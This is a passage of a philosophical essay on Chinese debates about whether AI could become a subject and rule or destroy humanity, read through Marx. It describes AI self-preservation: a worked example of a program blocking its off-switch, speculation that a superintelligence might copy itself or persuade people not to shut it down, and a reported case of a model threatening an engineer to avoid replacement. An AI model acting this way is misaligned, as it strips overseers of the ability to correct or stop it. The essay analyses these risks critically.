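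Wang Xingfu looks to two thinkers for a remedy. Walter Benjamin, a German critic writing between the world wars, compared catastrophe to a burning fuse that someone has to cut before the spark reaches the dynamite. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, thinks that people affected by a technology can change it through public debate and by taking part in its design. Wang calls these two extremes and says that the choice between them depends on how one judges the situation. It probably also depends on the risk. Feenberg's approach suits a delivery app, which the platform can fix after its riders complain, but it can't address extinction, because no one would survive to correct the mistake.

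By 2025, Wang Xingfu was more willing to make a judgment. His *Technological Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the Age of AI* (AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思, 2025) divides AI's development into three stages. In the first, AI assists people who make the decisions. In the second, people set a goal and an AI agent carries it out. In the third, AI can do most human work. He writes that an agent with humanlike intelligence that can perceive, plan and walk around the physical world independently will truly be a "humanlike" actor, and that people would then live alongside AI in a new civilization.

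He is not confident that they would live well. He praises the Chinese company DeepSeek for breaking an American monopoly, but adds that the field has gone from an age of empire to an age of warring states, and that governments at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 had pushed safety to the margins. He worries most that AI might gain control of nuclear weapons and start a devastating war. He also discusses two other dangers at length, one of which is tyranny. He argues that every tyranny so far has been open to change because intelligence is distributed at random, people inherit their traits biologically, rulers die, and people talk to one another. AI could remove these limits. For example, a ruler who could rely on AI instead of clever subordinates would have less reason to fear them.

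The other danger is that AI will destroy or enslave humanity. Wang Xingfu follows Geoffrey Hinton on this point, and compares people's future to that of mortals in Greek myth, whom the gods kept for their own amusement. He writes that people are raising a tiger cub and have to make sure it cannot kill them when it is grown. He wants developers to improve the uses of AI and stop chasing AGI or superintelligence for its own sake. He also argues that people must set bounds on AI's evolution, with human survival and dignity as an absolute limit.

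He still connects this with Marxism, but in an unusual way. He describes the contest between people who want to accelerate AI and people who want to pause it as, in a sense, one between capitalism and socialism, where socialism means restraint on behalf of everyone. By that standard, even a state laboratory would be on the capitalist side if it raced towards superintelligence, and no country could claim to be safe because of its constitution.

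### Self-consciousness and the power to rewrite rules

Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had expressed a similar fear earlier without starting from labor or practice. Jeff Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford who translated Chinese writing on AI, introduced Zhao's 2018 essay to English readers. According to Ding's summary, *The Bostrom of China?*, Zhao's near-term worries are self-driving cars, unemployment, the alienation of people from one another and AI weapons, while his long-term worry is the risk superintelligence poses to human existence. Zhao also thinks Marx failed to foresee high technology, which bears on the problem of unemployment.

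Zhao (2019) argues in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* that self-consciousness, rather than capacity, would make an AI dangerous. An AI that could reflect on its own system would know how to rebuild it with new rules. It would be even more dangerous if it invented its own all-purpose language, as powerful as a human one.

According to Xuejian Zhou's review of Zhao's 2022 book *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhao regards today's AI as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that follows rules step by step. Zhao thinks such a machine lacks subjectivity and cannot deal properly with problems that refer to themselves or involve infinity. In Zhao's view, a "super Turing machine" would have subjectivity and free will. It could change its own programs and society's norms to suit its needs or its greatest benefit, and it could use its own universal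 language to reinterpret and redefine every other program. Human existence would then be in danger, and the myth people told about AI would turn out to be an elegy for themselves.

Rewriting rules is a weaker test of subjecthood than it sounds. Programs have altered their own instructions since the first computers that stored programs in memory, and a program that does so is still an ordinary Turing machine. Zhao must mean something more, and Zhou's summary suggests that the machine would rewrite the rules to suit its own needs. Yuan says that AI has no needs and so cannot be a subject. Zhao could agree that a subject must have needs and still disagree with Yuan about whether a machine could ever come to have them, and neither has shown how to find out.

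In *The Mind of Artificial Intelligence and Its Limits* (人工智能的心智及其限度), the philosopher Qin Zizhong makes the related complaint that Zhao only defines human self-consciousness, without explaining how an AI might acquire it or how to test whether one has. Qin proposes a test based on values. He thinks that a mind's activity is guided by an order of values, which covers how it values itself, how it values its goals, and the relation between the two. These rankings should connect and carry over. For example, a system that puts its own survival above winning a game, and winning above saving electricity, should also put survival above saving electricity.

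Qin's test gives researchers something to look for, but a scheduling program can rank its tasks in a perfectly consistent order without being aware of itself. Self-aware people also often rank things inconsistently, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A system that ranked its own survival highly would be a concern whether or not it was self-aware.

Ding lists three safeguards that Zhao proposes. The first is practically unlimited energy, for instance from very efficient solar power, so that people and a superintelligence need not compete for it. The second is a kind of bomb that engineers should build into each system to destroy it if it tries to modify its programming. The third is a new world politics, which Zhao calls Tianxia (天下, "all under heaven"). Zhou describes this as a world system that excludes nobody and would use global authority to limit high-risk behavior and restrain capital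 and power.

Abundant energy would remove one reason for conflict but not others, such as the machine's interest in stopping people from switching it off. The bomb is cleverer because an AI would set it off by modifying its own programming, but an AI could still help engineers write its successor without triggering it. Tianxia would deal with the race between states that Yuan blames on capitalism, without first abolishing private property. However, rival governments would have to accept a common authority, and the race gives them a reason to refuse. Zhao's safeguards are useful mostly for showing how serious he thinks the danger is.

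### A society of several intelligences

Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, of Xiamen University, share Zhao's view that a superhuman AI is possible, and they hope to live with it. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* (从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会, 2023), they first argue that nothing in principle prevents a machine from having a mind. They rely on functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. A mousetrap, for example, is anything that catches mice, whether it is made of wood or steel. Likewise, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to certain behavior. Human and dog nervous systems can be in such a state, and perhaps a suitably programmed computer can too.

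Functionalists have a direct answer to Yuan. A robot that looks for a socket when its battery runs low is in a state that plays some of the role of hunger. Yuan would say that finding one does not matter to the robot. A functionalist would ask what "mattering" adds once the robot also gives up other goals to find a socket, learns where the sockets are and resists people who block its way. The theory of objectified labor does not address this disagreement, because the disagreement is about what the robot is like now, not who built it.

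Wang Xiaoyang and Ma deny that AGI is possible, although they think that superintelligence is. By AGI they mean a machine that matches human intelligence, and they argue that comparing the two would require telling them apart, which people cannot do. In their thought experiment, a virus kills humans but spares dogs, and surgeons save humanity by moving human brains into dogs' bodies. Everything people used to know about the difference between humans and dogs would then be useless. They say the difference between humans and an equally intelligent machine is no firmer, so the question of whether AGI is possible has no meaning. A superintelligence, however, would be so far ahead that nobody would mistake it for a person. They compare this to the way everybody can recognize a bald man even though nobody can say how many hairs make the difference.

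People's inability to draw a line between human and machine intelligence does not show that no machine can come close to that line. The comparison with baldness counts against that conclusion, since most bald men once had a head of hair that was hard to classify. A machine that ends up far beyond human intelligence may well have passed through a similar stage where it was hard to classify.

Wang Xiaoyang and Ma reject the usual method of listing the marks of a moral subject and checking whether AI has them, because people drew up all such lists with only humans in mind. They ask instead how humans became moral subjects. They draw on the theory of John Searle, the author of the Chinese room argument, about how social facts come to exist. A piece of paper, for example, counts as money because people declare it to be money and treat it that way. Wang and Ma say that humans likewise became moral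 subjects by declaring that they were. Humans could do this because they were self-aware and could act independently. In their view, an AI that was self-aware and could think and decide for itself could make the same declaration, and it would be a moral subject from the moment it came into existence.

But on Searle's theory, a declaration needs collective acceptance. Printing your own banknotes does not make them money. An AI's declaration would therefore count only if people accepted it, or if enough AIs accepted one another's. The theory also explains only who has a status, not who deserves it. Slaves were moral subjects even though slaveholding societies refused to recognize them as full moral subjects.

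Wang Xiaoyang and Ma think only two kinds of society are possible. A homo-intelligence society has room for one advanced intelligence, and each new one destroys and replaces the last. In a hetero-intelligence society, several coexist and benefit one another. They list nine kinds of possible member, including genetically enhanced humans, cyborgs, nanorobots, intelligent planets and swarms that exist only in virtual worlds. If homo-intelligence society continues, they expect people to have no advantage over a superintelligence, which might enslave them and use them as nourishment, as in the film *The Matrix*.

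Wang Xiaoyang and Ma would avoid this with laws, ethics committees and an effort to give machines compassion. They also want people to give up the principle that AI must always obey them. The aim is to turn a zero-sum game, in which one side gains only what the other loses, into a positive-sum game, in which both can gain. But they do not say what each side would gain, and a machine could still do better alone in a positive-sum game. Suppose that people and a superintelligence together produce 120 units of wealth a year, of which the machine gets 70, and that the machine could produce 100 alone. Cooperation creates more wealth, but the machine would be 30 units better off without people. Compassion might stop it from pursuing that gain, so the proposal depends largely on whether engineers can make a machine compassionate, and Wang Xiaoyang and Ma do not explain how they would do it.

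### From better tools to a new kind of being

Yang Qingfeng, who works on the ethics of technology at Fudan, rejects the common view that AI progresses continuously from narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence, becoming a better tool at every stage. In *Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI and an Ontological Inquiry* (人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析, 2025), he compares the history of AI to a rock that has cracks but has not yet split. He distinguishes three breaks. The technical break comes when AI turns from a tool into an agent, and the philosophical break comes when a superintelligent agent becomes a subject of knowledge. The ontological break, which concerns what exists and how, comes when a new kind of being appears and people's own way of existing changes or ends.

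Yang Qingfeng argues that interaction with the real world turns a tool into something like a subject. His main example is RT-2, a Google DeepMind system that uses a vision-language model to control a robot. RT-2 could carry out commands that were not in its robot training data and identify an object to use as a makeshift hammer. He sees in this a degree of subjecthood and a possible route to machine consciousness. He grants general AI only a functional "quasi-subjecthood" (拟主体性), and reserves full subjecthood for a superintelligence in which consciousness has emerged.

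Choosing a makeshift hammer is good evidence that a robot can generalize, but the robot could choose correctly without experiencing anything, so the choice is poor evidence of consciousness. Yang Qingfeng's argument about knowledge is more original. Current models learn from human records, so what they know comes from human experience. A machine that learned from its own sensors, or from dealing with other species, could have knowledge that no human body could have acquired. Liu Fangxi's claim that AI's intelligence belongs to human society would be much harder to defend for such a machine.

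Yang Qingfeng starts from Zhao's phrase "the upgrade of being" (存在的升级) to describe what this would mean for people. Zhao uses it for an invention that opens up new possible lives and so defines a new possible world. Wang Tian'en has made the phrase central to his own account of what AI means for human existence. Yang Qingfeng thinks it is too mild for superintelligence and prefers "the leap of being" (存在的飞跃), adapted from Søren Kierkegaard's leap of faith. He accepts that this leap might lead to the extinction of life and a "reset" of civilization, but most of his discussion is about how people and a superintelligence could get along.

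He proposes an "intelligence contract" (智能契约) between people and machines, on the grounds that they have no basic need to harm each other and that both develop better through contact. But contracts work best when each side could hurt the other by breaking them, and people would be far weaker than a superintelligence. David Hume thought that people who lived among rational but far weaker creatures would owe them gentle treatment, but would not be bound to them by rules of justice, because the weaker creatures could never enforce any.

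Yang Qingfeng also considers what a superintelligence might do if people tried to switch it off. It might freeze, copy itself elsewhere, or talk them out of it. Ideally, he thinks, it would treat humanity as its highest end and shut itself down, as a person might sacrifice their life. He considers this safer than a "Gödel bomb", a self-destruct device of the kind that Zhao recommends. But this ideal is hard to reconcile with his view of AI as a new subject that bargains with people, because a party that shuts itself down whenever the other asks is not an equal partner to a contract.

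In one passage he suggests that people may have to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. Abraham was prepared to kill his son at God's command until God stopped him, which makes the story a strange model for a safety policy. However, Yang Qingfeng describes his article as speculation about future possibilities and does not claim to show that superintelligence is feasible. In *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas* (超级智能与存在论难题的破解), Yang Qingfeng (2026) is more hopeful. He defines superintelligence by what it does and suggests that it might solve problems about existence that lie beyond experience. He thinks that scholars who dismiss superintelligence as a new sales pitch are right about the harm hype can do but miss this larger meaning.

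### Equal partners with built-in limits

Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), of Southeast University in Nanjing, argue that people are starting to adopt the values of AI, although value alignment is supposed to work the other way around. They call this reverse value alignment and describe three stages of it in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment* (逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构).

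The first stage is deception. A system may behave well in tests without having the values the tests are meant to measure, and a company may advertise it as ethical before anyone has checked. People then stop being careful. In the second stage, people hand over their authority on questions of value. They learn to put questions in the form the machine handles best, and may begin to think that way too. The third stage is "reverse colonization", in which people give priority to whatever a computer can calculate and treat everything else as marginal. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue compare this to Hegel's story of the master who comes to depend on his slave and is a master only in name. They add that the AI need not intend any of it.

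That last point is a strength of their account, because it makes reverse alignment possible with today's systems. It also means reverse alignment isn't evidence that AI is a subject. Xiao Feng's travelers, for example, had to enter their details exactly as the ticket system required, so they were adapting to a machine that nobody would call a subject.

Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue recommend treating people and AI as two subjects, although they think current AI is at most a "quasi-subject". They think it is moving towards independence, and cite a report by the AI company Anthropic of a model that threatened an engineer to avoid being replaced. In their view, people who insist on being the only subject will keep assuming that values pass only from people to AI, and will fail to notice when AI starts to shape human values. The two therefore want AI to have an equal place in the dialogue and a place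 in the chain of responsibility, where society can supervise and even punish it. They also think AI should have a robot body, because people acquire their values through their senses and not by maximizing a score.

They say the equality exists only "at the level of ideas", and their practical proposals are much less equal. They think human values come from having a limited life, and that people have designed AI with the fantasy of escaping such limits. So they would limit each system's lifespan, abilities, resources and social influence. One method is a decay function, which lowers a quantity over time. For example, a company might let a purchasing agent spend up to 8,000 yuan on an order at first and halve the limit every year, so that after three years it would be 1,000 yuan.

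A rule like this could be useful, since it would force the company to review an old system before trusting it with more. But the company could also replace the agent every January with a new one that has the full allowance, so the rule would limit each agent but not the series of agents. An expiry date also wouldn't give the agent humanlike values. Mortality shapes people's values because they care about dying, and an agent could have an expiry date without caring about it. The proposal is sensible as a way to control a dangerous tool, but if the AI really were an equal subject, weakening it a little more each year would be hard to justify.

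### Machines as descendants

Zhai Zhenming and Peng Xiaoyun, of Sun Yat-sen University, would grant real equality to a machine that became a subject, but they set the strictest condition for being one. In *How Will "Strong Artificial Intelligence" Change the World?* (“强人工智能”将如何改变世界), written after AlphaGo's first successes, Zhai and Peng (2016) call AlphaGo "weak" AI and say that it learns only in a metaphorical sense. A weak AI might well pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers, but that would not show that it had intentionality or felt anything. They suspect that consciousness depends on quantum mechanics, so that no machine built without quantum effects will have it, however closely its network imitates a brain. Until machines are conscious, a machine that gets out of control is the same kind of problem as a failing dam or an aircraft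 accident.

Quantum theories of consciousness are speculative, and few researchers accept them, but the ethical part of Zhai and Peng's argument does not depend on physics. They conclude that if people built a conscious "strong" AI with the same structure of personality as a human being, it would be a person and should have the same rights, moral standing and dignity as people do now.

They consider the objection that such beings might destroy humanity, and answer that people who fear this mistake a personal feeling for a valid judgment about value. If people create new subjects without designing their individual characters, they have in effect found a new way to have children. Descendants who outlive and outdo their ancestors would, in their view, be a new stage of human evolution, not a catastrophe. Even if the "posthumans" rose up and conquered the "prehumans", it would be one more of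 history's many conquests, not the end of the world.

Most parents can agree with the first half of this, since they hope their children will outlive them and do better. But this does not mean they would accept being killed by their children. The comparison with past conquests does little to support the second half, because conquest was often catastrophic for the conquered. If the new beings deserve rights because they are conscious persons, then so do the people they would replace. Zhai and Peng's principle of equality therefore forbids the conquest that they ask readers to accept calmly.

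Zhai and Peng's argument also requires certainty about whether another being is conscious, a question they describe as unsolved. They suggest that quantum entanglement may one day answer it, but for now people can only judge from behavior. If humanity gave way to machines that talked about their feelings as fluently as people do but had none, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. On Zhai and Peng's view of what matters, that would be the worst outcome.

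## Whether a machine must be a subject to endanger humanity

Zhai and Peng's worst case, in which machines without feelings replace humanity, could happen only if something that is not a subject can overpower people who are. Yuan Wei's *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (2021) contains the most direct Marxist argument that it cannot. Yuan not only denies that AI could rule people but also writes that AI itself carries no risk of ending human history or destroying humanity. Leaving aside his reasons for denying that AI can practise, the argument runs roughly as follows:

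1. People who fear AI rule assume that AI is human.
2. AI cannot practise, so it is not human.
3. *Missing:* only a human being, or at least a subject, can rule or destroy humanity.
4. So AI by itself cannot rule or destroy humanity.

Yuan never states or defends step 3, so he has shown only that one reason for fearing AI is a bad one. Similarly, if villagers fear a volcano because they believe an angry god lives in it, showing them that there is no god does not show that the volcano is safe.

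Step 3 also combines claims about ruling and destroying humanity that need separate treatment. Ruling arguably does require a subject, since a ruler gives orders and expects people to obey them. Destroying people on a huge scale does not. The plague of 1348 did not rule Europe, but it killed about a third of the population or more. Yuan writes that AI cannot rule humanity and still less destroy it, but a machine that is not a subject could more plausibly destroy humanity than rule it.

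Yuan could answer that AI, unlike the plague, is a tool, and that tools do nothing until people use them. This fits his view that all of AI's benefits and risks come from its use. But the answer depends on whether "use" includes switching on a system that then does something its owners never wanted. If so, his claim is true but does not rule out a machine that people can start and then cannot stop. Otherwise, he needs some evidence that such a machine is impossible.

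The word "surpass" causes a similar problem. Yuan denies that AI will surpass people in every respect but accepts that it can in one. He reports that a Baidu speech recognition system got 3.1% of words wrong in a test, against about 5% for an ordinary person. A dangerous system would need to surpass people at only a few things, such as breaking into computers and persuading people to help it.

### Goals without a self

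Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), both argue that people could lose control of AI. They assume that the AI would pursue some goal competently, not that it would be a person. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so a very capable system with a badly chosen goal would tend to resist correction.

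Suppose a warehouse program ranks its plans by the expected number of orders shipped, out of 1,000. It estimates a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off before it ships anything. A plan that leaves the switch alone scores 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. Another plan blocks the switch first, which takes up the time of 20 orders, and then ships the other 980 for certain, so the program picks that one. In general, if there are N orders, the probability of being switched off is p, and blocking the switch takes up the time of c orders, the program will block the switch whenever c is less than pN.

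Nothing in this calculation refers to a self, a need or a fear of death. Yuan would say that the purpose belongs to the warehouse company, not the program. He would be right, but the company still can't switch the program off. His point that AI only executes instructions doesn't show that the program is safe either, because it is executing its instructions perfectly.

The example works only if the program can represent the switch and block it, and if its score ignores the harm in doing so. The designers could subtract 200 orders for touching the switch, which would bring the second plan down to 780 and make it the worse one, but they might not think to subtract anything for persuading the night manager to go home early. Today's language models also don't explicitly calculate scores in this way. Engineers train them, and how far training produces stable goals is an empirical question. The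 argument therefore falls well short of showing that a catastrophe is likely. But it does describe a way of losing control that would not require a subject, and Yuan has no answer to it.

### Marx's automatic subject

Like Bostrom and Russell, whom a Marxist might distrust as outsiders, Marx wrote about people under the power of something that has no mind. In the machinery chapter of *Capital*, he says that the instrument of labor, once it becomes an automaton, confronts the worker as "dead labour, that dominates, and pumps dry, living labour-power." Yuan quotes this sentence when describing AI under capitalism. The verb in his Chinese translation is 支配 (to dominate or control), whereas the question in his title is whether AI will 统治 (rule) humanity. A defender could therefore say that dead labor controls people without ruling them. But in the same passage Yuan writes that AI becomes a power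 that exploits and enslaves workers, which is hard to distinguish from ruling them.

A passage in the same chapter suits the AI debate even better. In it, Marx discusses two descriptions of the automatic factory by Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired the factory system. In the first, workers of many kinds cooperate to tend a system of machines. In the second, the factory is a vast automaton made of mechanical and intellectual organs, all controlled by a self-regulating force. Marx points out that these descriptions are far from identical. In the first, the workers together are the subject and the machinery is the object. In the second, "the automaton itself is the subject", and the workers are merely its conscious organs, alongside the unconscious ones.

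In his best-known phrase of this kind, Marx calls value an *automatisches Subjekt*, an "automatic subject". A farmer who sells corn to buy clothes can stop once he has the clothes. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 ends up with more money than he started with, and he has as much reason to invest the £110 as he had to invest the £100. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital has no limits. He says value becomes an automatic subject by repeatedly changing from money into goods and back while it grows.

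Marx calls value an "automatic subject" (*automatisches Subjekt*), but the 1887 English translation has value that "assumes an automatically active character". In the next lines, it translates *Subjekt* as "active factor". Chinese editions use 主体 ("subject"), the same term that Chinese readers use in arguments about AI.

Hans-Georg Bensch, in *Zum „Automatischen Subjekt“*, argues that Marx chose the words "automatic subject" deliberately and meant them neither metaphorically nor ironically. He hears an allusion to Hegel's statement that the true has to be understood as subject as well as substance, and writes that what Hegel took for the truth is, for Marx, false. Bensch may well be right about Hegel, but it is hard to read the chapter without hearing some irony. Marx gives value the "occult quality of being able to add value to itself", says that it lays golden eggs, and ends by calling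 his formula the way capital appears at first sight in circulation. Later in the book he explains the added value by the unpaid labor of workers.

Marx does not think that value has a mind. Only the capitalist consciously aims at the growth of value, and Marx calls him "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". So Marx uses the word "subject" for a process without consciousness, at least when describing how it works under capitalism. Marxists who reserve the word for beings that engage in practice use it more strictly than he does.

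### The reply that domination is a relation between people

An orthodox Marxist can answer from the same pages that the domination of living labor by dead labor is the rule of some people over others by means of things. Marx says that Ure's first description, with the workers as subject, applies to every possible use of machinery on a large scale, while the second, with the machine as subject, is characteristic of its use by capital. The machine also has an owner, whose monopoly of the machinery gives him his power, and overlookers, who have replaced the slave driver's lash with a book of fines. If everyone stopped working for wages and trading goods, value would stop growing.

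Chen Junkun, a researcher in Marxism at Fudan, applies this reading to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence* (2025). He first argues that once people build the general intellect into machinery, it becomes independent of them and appears as if it were a subject, just as value becomes an automatic subject under capitalism. He even describes objectified knowledge as "living" and active. But when he turns to the worker's situation, he writes that capital's possession of the machine, and not the machine itself, stands against the worker.

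Chen Junkun also makes an argument about embodiment that bears on whether AI could rule. Through their bodies, people have a surrounding world of things that they can take hold of and own, but cannot be owned by. Chen thinks this one-way relation helps the old division between humans and things survive the challenge from AI, though he calls the human advantage in embodiment long-standing, not eternal. This argument is weaker than the one about capital. Companies own property without having bodies, and a machine could have power over people without owning them, as in Marx's account of the factory, where the instruments of labor employ the worker.

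The reply about relations between people is a good reading of Marx, but it helps Yuan less than it seems to, partly because Marx does not think anybody has to intend the domination. He says that when machinery becomes general in an industry, it drives the capitalist to lengthen the working day "without his being conscious of the fact". After Parliament shortened the day in the 1840s, factory owners pursued profit by running their machines faster. The spindles on one common type of spinning machine turned 5,000 times a minute in 1839 and 6,000 in 1862, and a factory inspector suspected that the strain was one cause of the workers' high death rate from lung disease. The warehouse program would similarly pursue its goal by other means if its designers penalized it only for touching the switch.

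Marx also shows that something can depend completely on people and still be out of their control. Value exists only because people keep working and trading, but no one person can stop it. A factory owner who slows his machines out of kindness loses business to his competitors. AI could likewise be out of people's control even though it needs them for electricity and repairs. Everyone together could switch it off, just as they could abolish money, but only if they could agree to do it.

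Machines are a more worrying case than value because a machine is a physical object and might keep running if people stopped cooperating. Value consists of people's relations, so it would vanish. Spinning machines could not run for long without people to tend them, and Marx's claim about every possible use of machinery presupposes a body of workers who could be the subject. A system that could maintain itself and defend its power supply would not need those workers. No such system exists, and it may be a long way off, but whether anyone could build one is an engineering question that Marx's theory of capital was never meant to answer.

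### Yuan's factual premises in 2026

Yuan's second step rests partly on dated claims about AI. He held that AI executes rules or algorithms within a range that people have set, creates nothing new, and does not really learn.

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, reported that a model had solved open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A solution to a supposedly open problem may turn out to have already been published. But a proof that nobody had found before is new in any ordinary sense, and it would contradict Yuan's claim that AI cannot invent even one new thing.

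Yuan says that people set the limits within which AI works, which can mean two things. A program cannot do what its code and parameters do not allow, which is true of all software. People also tell a system what it may and may not do, and it can break these rules while still operating within its code and parameters. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation had acted outside their assigned task. Yuan's argument is about the limits set by code and parameters, but only the rules about what a system may do protect people.

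Neither the proofs nor the test tells us whether a model learns in Yuan's sense, as part of a subject's own development.

### Behavior and practice

A Marxist of Yuan's school can accept all of this evidence and deny that it is relevant to the main point, because behavior is not practice. Erdős posed his problems because he wanted to know the answers, and he offered cash prizes for many of them, which a model has no use for. Developers chose the goals of the model's training and decided what would count as success. Mathematicians will judge whether a proof is interesting and decide what to do with it.

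The same reply applies to agents that depart from their task. People designed the test, the scoring and the training, so an agent that pursues a score in a way nobody wanted is carrying out a human goal badly. This is not a strike, because the agent has no demands and does not belong to a class with interests of its own. A runaway train is also out of its driver's control, but that does not make it a subject of history. Chen Junkun reasons similarly about ability, citing the Chinese room to show that intelligent behavior need not mean that a machine possesses general intellect. He says it may still be too early to discuss whether AI has become a subject.

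This reply is consistent, and no test score refutes it, but it cannot support Yuan's conclusion. Yuan infers that AI will never surpass people in every respect because it lacks practice, which follows only if practice affects what a being can do. If solving new problems takes practice, then a model that solves them either practises to some extent or is a counterexample. If it does not, AI might acquire every dangerous ability without ever practising, and a machine can kill people without being a subject, as runaway trains do.

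### Sun Xiangchen on "ontological isolation"

The reply also resembles a habit that Sun Xiangchen, Jia Zihan and Zhang Qi (2026), in *Philosophical AI*, criticize in philosophers generally. Sun is a philosopher at Fudan, and his co-authors are an intern at Microsoft AI Asia and its president. They say much philosophy of AI tries to establish an "ontological isolation" (本体论隔离) between humans and AI by looking for a feature that only humans have and using it to put the two into separate kinds of being.

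Sun Xiangchen and his co-authors think the search for a boundary between humans and AI keeps failing because philosophers took the method from an older question, how humans differ from animals, which Mencius asked in ancient China. Animals change so slowly that a good answer could last for centuries, while AI can make an answer obsolete in a few years. People thought machines couldn't make intuitive decisions until AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol went beyond what people understood about Go. They also thought machines couldn't create art until programs began to produce pictures and songs. Sun and his co-authors call the search for a boundary a defense mechanism and say it turns the limited features of one species into a standard for all intelligence.

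They do not discuss Yuan, but their criticism fits his claims about creativity very well. It doesn't fit his claims about needs. No game of Go and no picture bears on whether AI needs anything, so nothing in the history they tell has moved that boundary. A run of failed tests may mean that people and AI don't differ in any important way, or that philosophers kept choosing bad tests for a real difference.

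They themselves propose treating AI as an intelligent subject of at least human rank, but their evidence is thin. Microsoft's team built one AI agent from Sun Xiangchen's publications and another from those of a well-known American philosopher, whom they do not name, and had the two debate the family. In early versions, the debate kept returning to the same points. In the last version, Sun's agent defended his position with the phrase "a rooted freedom", which Sun had never used but found entirely consistent with his theory. The agent also gave an account of family and freedom quite different from the one in his unpublished draft. Sun concludes that the agent was more like a friend who worked with him than a tool.

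The result is interesting, but Sun Xiangchen was judging an agent that argued for his own views, on a platform that his co-author's company had made. The agent had picked up the phrase from the internet. He admits he can't easily tell whether its new ideas came from developing his theory or from hallucination, and says a hallucination would still be useful if it held up logically. That is true, but its usefulness would be a poor reason to call the agent a subject.

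Sun Xiangchen and his co-authors link danger to subjecthood much as Yuan does, but they disagree with him about whether AI is becoming a subject. They describe technology first as a tool, then as a system with its own logic that presses people into its service, and finally as a subject that might evolve without people and subordinate them. Yuan says that AI cannot rule because it is not a subject, whereas they say that it is becoming one, that alignment is far from enough to restrain it, and that humans and AI living together may be the only way out. But the reasons they give for worrying are that AI improves very fast and makes decisions nobody can explain, which would also be reasons to worry about a machine with no inner life.

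### What would count against the orthodox view

If behavior is never evidence of practice, one should ask what would be. A Marxist could start with a fairly modest ability that Sun Xiangchen and his co-authors mention, which is to act in an open and changing situation, take in the results and adjust the next action. When they wrote, they considered AI weak at this. An agent that mastered it would do much of what a worker does on the job, though it might still have no needs and no place in society.

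The orthodox reply is that the training goals and the social relations remain human, but both claims could turn out to be false. A system might choose what to learn and train its own successors for ends that no person had set. A large group of AI agents might divide up work, trade, enforce rules that nobody had written for them, and carry on after the people had left. If a system kept protecting something even when this lowered every score its developers had trained it to raise, that would suggest it had needs. The evidence would not be conclusive, since faulty training could produce the same behavior, but it would give Yuan's defenders a reason to reconsider.

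Those who hold that AI cannot practise could always answer that people built the first system, so everything after it is indirectly human labor. If they would give this answer whatever happened, then "AI cannot practise" is a statement about where AI came from. The statement may be true, but no discovery about AI could then count against it, and nobody could use it to predict what AI will do.

The claim that AI cannot rule or destroy humanity is much easier to refute, at least in principle. It would be false if a system with no needs or awareness kept people from switching it off and did them enormous harm. Yuan's account of practice might still be correct in that case. Engineers can test some of the relevant behavior in advance and on a small scale, such as whether a system lets its operators interrupt it when interruption would lower its score, without first deciding whether the system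 is a subject.

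## Which catastrophic risks Chinese philosophers discuss in print, and why

Several philosophers in China have written that AI could destroy humanity, some of them in the country's most prestigious journals, though someone who had read only Yuan Wei might think they were not free to. Han Shuifa (2019), a professor of philosophy at Peking University, writes on the first page of *Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能时代的人文主义) that AI may develop into a superintelligence that surpasses people in every intellectual respect, and might then dominate, enslave or even exterminate them. The table compares his article with nine other papers.

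| Year | Author | Journal | Author's affiliation or field | Position on catastrophe | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Zhai and Peng | *Academic Frontiers* (人民论坛·学术前沿) | Philosophy, Sun Yat-sen University | Conscious machines might conquer people, but this would not be a catastrophe | The machines would be humanity's descendants |
| 2018 | Zhao Tingyang | *Philosophical Trends* (哲学动态) | Philosophy, CASS | Admits a threat to human existence | A superintelligence could change its own programming |
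| 2019 | Zhao Tingyang | *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* (自然辩证法通讯) | Philosophy, CASS | Admits danger from a self-conscious AI | It could rebuild itself with new rules |
| 2019 | Han Shuifa | *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学) | Philosophy, Peking University | Admits a risk of extermination, but is optimistic | People can go on evolving too |
| 2019 | Xiao Feng | *Marxism Research* (马克思主义研究) | Philosophy of technology | Dismisses the fear that AI will overtake people | Each machine does one job |
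| 2020 | Sun Weiping | *Social Sciences in China* | Philosophy, Shanghai University | Admits that people may become slaves of technology | AI is becoming an alien power over its makers |
| 2021 | Wang Shuixing | *Marxism Research* | School of Marxism, Jiangxi Normal University | Admits a danger to human survival | Private capital controls AI and its use in weapons |
| 2021 | Liu Haijun | *Marxism Research* | Tianjin Normal University | Admits that AI could wipe out humanity | Capitalists compete for profit |
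| 2022 | Wang Shuixing | *Marxism Research* | School of Marxism, Jiangxi Normal University | Dismisses the singularity and the end of humanity | People can govern what they create |
| 2025 | Yang Qingfeng | *Social Sciences in China* | Technology ethics, Fudan University | Admits possible extinction | Machines may learn from the world without supervision |

Only two of the ten papers dismiss the danger to human survival outright, and both appeared in *Marxism Research*. The other two papers from that journal acknowledge the danger but blame capitalism for it. The three articles from *Social Sciences in China* attribute the danger to AI itself.

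The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences runs both journals, so an academy-wide publishing rule cannot explain the difference. Its Institute of Philosophy also publishes *Philosophical Trends*. The *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* belongs to the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which mainly trains natural scientists. Zhao wrote both papers from these last two journals, so the papers are better evidence of Zhao's views than of the editors' preferences.

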